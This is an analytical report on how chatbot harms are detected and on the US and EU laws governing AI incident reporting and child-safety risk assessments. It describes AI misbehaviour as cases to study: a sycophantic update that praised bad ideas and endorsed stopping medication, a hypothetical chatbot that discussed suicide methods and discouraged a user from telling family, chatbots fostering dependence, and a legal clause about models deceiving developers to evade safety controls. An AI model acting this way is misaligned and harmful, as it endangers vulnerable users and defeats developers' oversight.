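A group may also send more reports because its members are more likely to complain. If a group sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its members are at most 25% more likely than average to report a harm, their true risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 / 1.25). Nobody knows how much the likelihood of reporting a harm varies among chatbot users.

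The test would have missed the April update if the groups were defined by age and sex, because a fault that affects everyone equally doesn't change any group's share of complaints. An analyst could instead treat each version as a group and compare its share of complaints with its share of conversations. The company would have to supply the versions and the number of conversations.

### What incident databases leave out

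Most public records of harm from AI come from the news. The AI Incident Database collects reported incidents, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. Both help people learn what can go wrong, but they over-represent dramatic events and stories in English.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such data tracks real events. They defined six phases based on those used for epidemics, from no known occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and mitigated. They classified each month of driverless-car incidents twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using the crash reports that California requires companies to file.

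The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for late news coverage barely improved it. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 crash reports. This is strong evidence against using news counts to track minor crashes, though news coverage may be more complete for deaths.

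Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data instead of leaving it to a formula. They show that a reader of the incident reports could identify major changes in California, such as the arrival and departure of the company Cruise. But they had already analysed the official records, so this wasn't a blind test. Deepfakes have no official records, so they estimated use partly from the popularity of software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their six-phase rule classified the latest period as "mitigated", but they overrode it because they saw no evidence that anyone had reduced the risk. That may be right, but another panel could have decided differently.

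### Separating harm from use

A chatbot with three times as many users may cause more total harm even if it has become safer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate harm and exposure separately in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They start by asking in how many conversations each year a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it.

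Incident databases gave very different answers.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual incidents in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |

Two entries account for nearly all of the increase in the second row. One describes chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other is OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. A company that publishes such figures can therefore look far more dangerous than one that keeps them secret.

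Mengesha and colleagues then used surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's figures to estimate that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. They call this pattern "mitigating", a label that had a probability of 58.6% under their model.

The 60% figure is probably much too high. It comes from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary use. The estimates also rely on the assumptions that the same share of users discussed suicide throughout both years and that other chatbots performed like ChatGPT. The estimated improvement is therefore largely OpenAI's own reported improvement applied to the whole industry. Annual totals would also hide a fault that lasted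 only a few days.

### Why a user's death doesn't show the cause

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that more than 1 billion people used ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT caused none of the deaths.

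If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 5%, about 87 more or fewer users would die each week. Nobody could tell which was happening by collecting stories of users who had died, and people whom a chatbot helped rarely make the news. The true rate among users could also differ from the world average, since users differ from the world population in age and country, and some turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis.

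Transcripts are better evidence of harm than knowing only that someone used a chatbot. They can show that the chatbot gave a person dangerous information or discouraged them from seeking help, and a court may hold the company responsible for that. But transcripts don't show what the person would have done otherwise, or whether the product causes more deaths than it prevents.

Doctors sometimes stop a drug to see whether a reaction goes away, and occasionally restart it to see whether the reaction returns. An AI company can run a similar test without putting anyone at risk, by giving the same conversation many times to several versions of its model. This could show that an update caused a dangerous reply, but not that the reply caused an injury.

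### Studies that could show cause

A staged rollout, in which randomly chosen users get a new version first, could provide better evidence. Random selection makes these users similar to those who still have the old version, so if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the update is probably the cause. OpenAI ran a similar A/B test before the April update, but the test didn't measure harm.

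Suicide is too rare for most such tests. If each group had 10 million users for four weeks, about 69 people in each would die by suicide at the average rate. An update that raised the risk by 20% would add about 14 deaths, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Signs of suicidal thinking in conversations are much more common. If 0.15% of users showed them in a given week, each group would have 15,000 such users, and a 5% increase would be easy to detect. That increase would be harder to interpret, though, because a more sympathetic chatbot might encourage people to mention thoughts they already had.

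If everyone gets an update at once, researchers can compare the weeks before and after it. News events, holidays and new users can also change the figures, so the comparison is more convincing if the harm falls again after a rollback. Researchers could also follow the same people over time, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues did with rofecoxib, so that lasting differences between users don't distort the comparison.

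Health records could show what happened to users after their conversations. With users' consent, researchers could link the ChatGPT version they used and how much they used it to hospital visits and deaths. It would be better to compare people who get a new version early in a staged rollout with those who get it later than to compare users with non-users, because people in distress may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Even then, suicide would probably be too rare to study, and researchers would have to look at emergency visits or self-harm, which are more common.

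### What OpenAI found in its own logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates for October 2025 as percentages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts them into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
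|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in distress anyway.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad responses, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to estimate how common the signs were. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 300 wrongly. The company would report a rate of 0.07%, although the true rate was 0.05%.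 Detectors also miss cases. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content it should have blocked.

OpenAI also claimed that an update to GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards than the 15 August version. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, although pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of their ratings.

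The model's responses very probably improved, since the clinicians and the automated tests both found large gains. But OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and then measured how often it did. It didn't measure whether fewer users came to harm. A juice maker that checks its pasteuriser's temperature doesn't measure harm directly either, but it can rely on research showing how many bacteria the heat kills. Nobody has shown how much a better response reduces the risk of suicide.

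If the October 2025 percentages still applied to a billion weekly users, about 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning each week and 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. These projections are rough because both the models and the users have changed since then. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered it alongside a separate report that safeguards meant to warn parents hadn't done so. OpenAI's compliance figures wouldn't show such a failure, because a response can meet the company's standards even if the warning never reaches a parent.

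### Reading the logs without reading everyone's chats

People can't review this many conversations. Spending five minutes on each of 1.2 million users a week would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up.

Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns in chats while showing employees as little private text as possible. Its Claude model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, which can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Clio hides very small groups because they could identify someone, so it may also hide a new harm that affects only a few people. Dai and colleagues point out that a collection of all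 chats offers different insights from reports by people who believe something went wrong.

A drug maker usually has to wait for a doctor or patient to suspect that its product caused harm, while a chatbot company has the exact conversation, the chatbot version that produced it and millions of other conversations that it can often compare it with the same day. But the company's records normally end when the user closes the chat, so they don't show whether the person went to hospital or felt better the next morning. A developer also has no logs from copies of its model that other people run on their own computers.

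More complete monitoring also has drawbacks for users. Someone who believes that employees, parents or the police may see a conversation about suicide might stop asking for help. Automated analysis lets fewer people see the text, but the company's software still processes private conversations, which users may also reasonably object to.

Outsiders mostly see only what companies choose to publish. Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 in an investigation into user safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Subpoenas can uncover records that a company would prefer to keep private, but they are poorly suited to weekly surveillance.

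A regulator could instead copy the FDA's Sentinel system and send the company a program that counts cases of a particular harm for each version of its AI. The company would return the totals without sharing private conversations. The regulator would still need to check that the company had included every version and every relevant chat, because leaving out the worst ones would make the product look safer than it is.

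## Who must report an AI incident, to whom and how fast

A company that finds signs of harm in its chat logs usually does not have to disclose them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to report some incidents to a government. But the most detailed European rule covers products such as hiring software, and the American incident laws cover disasters, so they may not cover a chatbot that harms one person at a time.

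### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting article of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report any "serious incident" to the authority that polices products in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

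- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone died. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of individuals' legal protections that affects people in several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

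Someone other than the provider may be using the system when it fails, such as an employer that bought hiring software. According to the law firm Freshfields, that user takes on the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for example if it gets no answer within 24 hours.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate and correct the fault, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could hide the cause. Software companies are used to patching faulty products within hours, and one that keeps an exact copy of the faulty version could probably roll back at once and still preserve the evidence.

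The rule has had little effect so far. It has applied since August 2026, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define those systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 73 also required guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) had only a draft ready that September.

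Even when the rule takes full effect, it won't cover an ordinary chatbot, because general conversation isn't a listed use. A talking toy could be high-risk if its AI were a safety component. Under the Digital Omnibus, though, functions meant only for assistance or convenience don't count as safety components, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a bear like Kumma.

### The EU's rule for the most advanced models

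Article 55 of the same law does apply to the big chatbot companies. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

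The law sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. It has been able to enforce the legal duties behind the code since 2 August 2026.

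### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

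- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon.

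From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could in principle check whether a company reported the incidents it should have.

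Mengesha and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws apply to only a few developers and don't require anyone to make the reports public. As of May 2026, they knew of no jurisdiction outside the EU and these two states that required reports of AI incidents.

California's SB 243 is aimed at consumers, but it doesn't require incident reports. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

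| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public or confidential | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish | Set nationally; the AI Office can fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
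| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No duty to publish | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, with a yearly anonymised summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
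| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | None; a count of crisis referrals | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention | Public | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Food (US) | Most food makers | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 24 hours | FDA | Not normally published | Possible prosecution |
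| Drugs (US) | Manufacturers | Serious, unexpected reaction, even if the company doubts the link | 15 days | FDA | Published without patients' names | FDA can withdraw approval |
| Vehicles (US) | Manufacturers | Company decides that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | NHTSA | Public | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million |

The deadlines for AI look strict beside those for drugs. The bigger difference is in the triggers, as two examples show.

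### A flattering update that nobody can prove hurt anyone

Suppose a company releases an update like the one OpenAI released in April 2025. The chatbot praises terrible ideas and tells a user they were right to stop taking their medication. The company rolls the update back within a week, and nobody has evidence that it injured anyone.

None of these laws would require a report. Article 73 doesn't apply because the chatbot isn't high-risk. Article 55 probably does cover the model, but its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The company would have to report if it learned that the user had ended up in hospital, because the definition includes harm caused indirectly and isn't limited to physical health. In California and New York, the flattery wouldn't count as a catastrophe, and the company never lost control of its model. SB 53 does require a report of one kind of fault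 that has hurt nobody, a model deceiving its own developer, but this model deceived users.

OpenAI published a detailed account of its update anyway. Another company could have rolled back such an update quietly, and other developers training models on thumbs-up ratings would have learned nothing from it.

### A death after long conversations

Suppose a user in France dies by suicide after months of conversations in which a chatbot discussed methods and discouraged them from telling their family, and the company has the transcripts.

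Article 73 still doesn't apply, but Article 55 very likely does, because death is the first outcome on the list and "indirectly" is a broad word. A company that had signed the code would have 10 days to report. It could still argue that its model didn't lead to the death, so there was no serious incident to report. A drug maker couldn't use that argument for a death that a doctor had reported as a suspected side effect.

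The time limit also starts only when the company learns of the incident. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI 137 days after his death. If a company first learned of a death from a lawsuit filed that late, it could meet a 10-day deadline and still report 147 days after the person died. Nearly all of that delay would occur before the company knew about the death, so a shorter deadline would hardly help.

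If the user had lived in California, SB 53 would probably not require a report. One death is far below the threshold of 50, and a chatbot that keeps talking as designed isn't obviously out of control. Even 60 such deaths probably wouldn't count, because they would happen in separate conversations rather than a single incident. New York's law would probably give the same result, based on Mengesha and colleagues' description.

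Under SB 243, a company would count an incident only if its chatbot had referred the user to a crisis service, and then only as one referral in a yearly total. A rising total could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at noticing them, or that the company had more users. The figures will be hard to interpret unless companies also publish how many people use their chatbots and how often the chatbots should have made a referral but didn't.

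Smaller companies have even fewer duties. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model isn't a frontier developer, so the disaster laws don't apply to it. The model's developer may have a duty to report in Europe, but may never see complaints about the app. Complaint channels under California's newer Adam's Law may reveal some of these cases.

The 15-day rule makes drug companies report a single death suspected to be linked to their product, but no American law on AI incidents yet requires the same of chatbot companies. Legislators reasonably began with catastrophes, since a stolen model or a biological weapon could do far more damage than any one conversation.

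### Have real incidents left a trace of reporting?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared real incidents with the reporting and monitoring duties in existing frameworks. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, removing scams, misinformation, malicious misuse and other cases they considered less relevant. They then used software to search the accounts of each incident for evidence of nine practices drawn from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

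A study of 480 AI incidents found no evidence of reporting in 82.9% of those judged relevant to Article 73 of the AI Act. In 77.1% of all 480 incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 456 of the incidents (95%), and companies discovered only 24 through their own monitoring.

The 82.9% is best read as the share of incidents in which the public couldn't tell whether any authority had been informed. Reports to a regulator are usually confidential, so a news story may not mention a report even if the company made one. These figures don't show that companies broke the law. Article 73 didn't apply until August 2026, so nearly all of these incidents happened before anyone had to report them. The study also didn't establish which systems would legally have been high-risk.

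The share that outsiders discovered is more informative, but probably too high because the database relies on public accounts. A fault that a company finds and fixes quietly may never appear in it, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge.

They found that 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most useful single measure. However, they used the way an incident was detected as part of their evidence of monitoring, so incidents caught by a company's own monitoring were bound to score well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether monitoring makes companies better at anything else.

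A more useful study would ask lawyers to judge, from the facts of each incident, whether each law would have required a report if it had been in force. Judging by the two examples above, many harmful chatbot conversations would not have to be reported in the United States.

### The case for making companies report

American drug companies have had to report side effects since 1962. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and their Stanford colleagues trace this system to a disaster in the 1930s, when more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had sold without safety tests. They want a similar system for AI and looked at 11 existing ones for ideas, including those for drugs, vaccines, aircraft, vehicles and cyberattacks.

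They argue that regulators know too little to write good rules. Developers can't foresee everything a general-purpose model will do, and they often keep what they learn private. Reports of actual harm would show regulators which dangers are real and perhaps which are rarer than people feared. People who doubt that AI needs much regulation therefore also have a reason to want these reports.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, reached similar conclusions. If companies must report by outcome, such as a death or a financial loss, a regulator doesn't have to list every possible danger in advance. When one company reports a fault, other developers can check their own models for it. The report also considers the cost fairly low, since a company has to act only when an incident happens. This is a little optimistic,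 because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and noticing incidents requires constant monitoring, which costs money.

### Too many reports

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than a regulator can handle. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week had chats that showed signs of suicidal planning. If it had to report all of them each week, it would send about 62 million reports a year, roughly ten times as many as the FDA processes.

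Both groups of researchers would therefore start by requiring developers to report a narrow set of incidents and letting everyone else report voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues would begin with severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and widen the requirement as the regulator learned more. They accept that this could direct attention to more speculative dangers, but say it doesn't make existing harms less important.

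That concern is justified, given how narrow the American laws turned out to be. But a narrow duty doesn't have to be limited to catastrophes. The 15-day drug rule is narrow, yet a single patient's case is enough to trigger it. A similar rule for chatbots could cover deaths, hospital admissions and suicide attempts when someone has told the company that its product may have contributed. It would probably produce far fewer reports than a duty to report worrying conversations.

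Bommasani and colleagues also suggest exempting developers from filing some reports if they test a product thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This seems unwise, because user reports are most valuable when a fault gets past the tests, as it did with OpenAI's April update.

### Reports as evidence against the company

A company that reports a death may be giving evidence to the family's lawyers. It may also worry about its reputation or an investigation. These fears give it a reason to look less hard for incidents, since it can't report the ones it doesn't know about.

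According to act legal, the Commission says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company about the regulator, but the facts in the report remain just as useful to someone suing the company.

Aviation has gone further, with a confidential system for reporting safety problems and near misses that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People who report get some protection from penalties, including suspension of a pilot's licence, and NASA removes identifying details before it releases the reports. Gailmard and colleagues say the system has significantly improved aviation's safety culture. They propose something similar for AI, with protection for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent.

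The comparison with aviation works better for near misses than for incidents in which someone was hurt. A pilot who admits to a near miss has usually hurt nobody, so keeping the report confidential harms no victim. If an AI user has died, shielding the company from a lawsuit could deprive the family of compensation and of the chance to learn what happened. Aviation sends accidents to a separate federal board, which investigates them publicly.

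AI could copy that division. Companies would have to report deaths and serious injuries, without any protection from lawsuits. Companies and their employees could report near misses, such as an update that a company withdraws before anyone is known to be hurt, to a confidential system. OpenAI's testers felt that something was slightly off before the April release. A confidential report might have prompted someone outside the company to ask what it was, though it is doubtful that this would have happened in the few days available.

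### Harms with uncertain causes

The test "directly or indirectly leads to" is hard to apply to a suicide, which usually has many causes. Before the law was in force, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified the difficulty of applying the serious-incident threshold uniformly as a key problem. Two companies with identical transcripts could reach opposite conclusions in good faith, and the more cautious one would look more dangerous because it reported more incidents.

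Drug regulators largely avoid this problem by asking for suspicions instead of proof. The EU partly follows this approach, because a provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, but the provider still decides whether it suspects one. A clearer rule would start the reporting period when a relative, doctor, coroner or court tells the company that its chatbot may have contributed to a death.

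Such reports still wouldn't show how dangerous a chatbot is without figures on how many people use it and what they use it for, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. A reporting law could require those figures too, but none of the American laws in the table does so for chatbot conversations.

### Nobody to read the reports

Incident reports are useful only if regulators read them and act on them, and the FDA took 15 months to address a whistleblower's complaint about Abbott's formula factory. AI regulators would start with far fewer resources than the FDA has. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic received $4 billion from Amazon alone. Most state legislatures have no technical advisers of their own. Reading reports can also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal system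 for compulsory cyberattack reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be much greater.

Their main reply is to use existing agencies. Reports of faults in AI medical devices would go to the FDA, and reports of faults in cars to NHTSA. Outside researchers could also help. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, academics investigated reports of drug reactions and found some dangers faster than the FDA did alone. Similar work on AI incidents would require regulators to share the reports, at least in anonymised form, which the EU and New York laws don't oblige them to do.

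The reply is weakest for chatbots, because no existing American agency has the job of making conversation safe. Reports in California go to an emergency office, and those in New York go to a financial regulator. Both may handle a stolen model well, but neither is obviously suited to noticing that three teenagers in different states had similar conversations with chatbots before they died. California does have an Office of Suicide Prevention, which by law receives a yearly count of referrals.

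## A risk assessment before release: California's Adam's Law

Incident reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is closer to the food rules. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must document a risk assessment before offering a new or substantially modified version, and must take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death.

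### Which companies and which harms

The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, California's earlier chatbot law. The definition covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that a chatbot can meet this definition even if the company doesn't market it as a companion, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The law excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and standalone voice assistants. It also exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for education or that organisations offer only to their staff.

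Adam's Law defines a child as anyone under 18. A company must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the safeguards meant for children. If it bars children, it only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. Under the final text, Anthropic would still have to check ages if its chatbot met the definition.

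The law is less clear about a company that skips age checks and gives everyone the safeguards. It requires a risk assessment from operators that allow children "once age has been determined", and such a company never determines anyone's age. The company might argue that it doesn't need an assessment, but a court could easily reject that argument, since some of its users would obviously be children.

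The assessment concerns four "covered harms" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legal privacy rights
- illegal discrimination

Industry groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to the "reasonable child" test for the second harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). They said it would be nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in development and resilience. The test's vagueness could also hurt children, because a company might discount a danger to a depressed teenager if most teenagers would be unaffected. But the test doesn't apply to suicide and self-harm, which are physical harms.

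### What the assessment must contain

The company must summarise the results of any tests it ran for each harm and describe its methods in general terms. It must cite the research and public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it consulted, and describe any child safety experts who helped it develop new tests. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests. This rule is useful because a company can train a model to do well on published questions without making it safer in real conversations.

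Adam's Law doesn't name any tests or set a minimum number. The company has to mitigate only the risks "identified in the risk assessment", so a company that searches less thoroughly has fewer risks to mitigate. Unlike the juice rule, the law doesn't require written reasons for dismissing a hazard.

The law requires some safeguards for children regardless of what the assessment finds. The chatbot must refer a suicidal child to a crisis service. By default, it must not send push notifications or let a child use it for more than one hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

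These safeguards replace SB 243's protections for known minors, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break. According to Eichen and Leong, the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin in July. The old protections seem to end in January, which would leave children without either set of protections for six months.

### Which updates count

A substantial modification is a "new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The second phrase could apply to all three kinds of change or only to "other update". If it applies to all three, a company could release a new version without an assessment if it considered the changes minor. If it applies only to "other update", every new version would need an assessment. In either case, the company initially decides whether an assessment is needed.

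The definition has no exception for urgent safety patches. If a company discovers that its chatbot is encouraging self-harm, a patch that materially changes the chatbot's behaviour would apparently need an assessment first. A chatbot that is already on sale on 1 July 2027 needs no assessment until the company substantially modifies it. This exemption matters mainly for small apps that rarely change, because large companies update their chatbots often.

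### Audits, complaints and penalties

Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must have an independent auditor examine their child safety controls by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot is released after that date. They need another audit every two years. After the first audit, they also need one before releasing any substantial modification that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Smaller companies don't need audits until 2032, but they still have to assess risks. Some specialist companion apps probably fall below the revenue threshold, even though they encourage the kind of attachment that worried legislators.

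The auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit and must report how the company tested whether its safeguards work. The company sends a summary of this report to the state's Attorney General within 30 business days and posts a more general summary online within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with trade secrets removed, but must keep it confidential.

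SB 1119 does not require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although its official digest, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), still includes that requirement. The bill contains two versions of the audit section, and the perjury rule appears only in the one that would have applied if a separate bill on AI auditors had failed. That bill became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It sets rules on auditors' independence and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. Since the first child safety audits are due by that date, a company could apparently complete its first one in 2028 with an auditor who hadn't registered.

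Adam's Law also creates two complaint channels. From July 2027, a company must let anyone report a child safety incident to it directly, and by January 2028 the Attorney General must open a channel for consumers. The Attorney General's channel could reveal problems with small apps that the frontier AI laws don't cover. But the company doesn't have to answer complaints or pass them on, and the Attorney General doesn't have to publish them or search them for patterns.

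The law has no general requirement that companies report a child's death to the state. If a company knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. A dead child's parents will usually know already, so the main benefit is that the company can't delete evidence the parents might need in court. California will still receive the yearly count of crisis referrals under SB 243, but that count won't show which children died.

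Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the company broke the rules on crisis help, default settings or harmful behaviour, among others. They can't sue under this law over a missing risk assessment. Only prosecutors can enforce that duty, and nobody has to send them the assessments.

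### An invented update: a warmer chatbot with a longer memory

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue runs a chatbot for people aged 13 and over. In October 2029, after its first audit, the company plans an update that would make the chatbot's replies warmer and extend its memory of conversations from two weeks to six months.

The longer memory is almost certainly a substantial modification, because it changes what the chatbot can do. The warmer tone is more debatable. If the company released the two changes separately, it might decide that the new tone was too minor to assess. The law has no rule for adding up small changes like those that combined badly in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

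The law allows chatbot memory for children under 16 only if a parent turns it on. For those aged 16 and 17, the company can leave memory on by default if effective controls stop it from weakening the other safeguards, for example by preventing the chatbot from returning to an earlier conversation about self-harm. The company would therefore need to test these controls too.

It would choose the tests itself. The most useful tests would simulate conversations over several weeks, since both changes matter most in long relationships. Testers could check whether the chatbot still refers a suicidal child to a crisis service after 50 friendly chats, and whether it encourages a lonely child to depend on it. They could also check whether the chatbot reveals one child's secrets to a sibling using the same phone, uses what it remembers to sell things, or gives worse advice after learning a child's religion.

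Suppose the old version encourages unhealthy reliance in two of 1,000 test conversations, and the new one does so in six of 1,000. If the two versions were equally risky, eight bad conversations would split at least this unevenly about 29% of the time. The company could honestly conclude that its test hadn't shown an increase in risk. If it ran 10,000 conversations with each version and found the same rates, the counts would be 20 and 60, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

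The larger test would trigger an audit before release, while the smaller one might not, so the law gives the company a reason to test less. The company could also add a filter, test again and find no increase in risk. That would be a good outcome if the filter worked, but the law doesn't specify whether the company should compare the risk before or after it adds safeguards.

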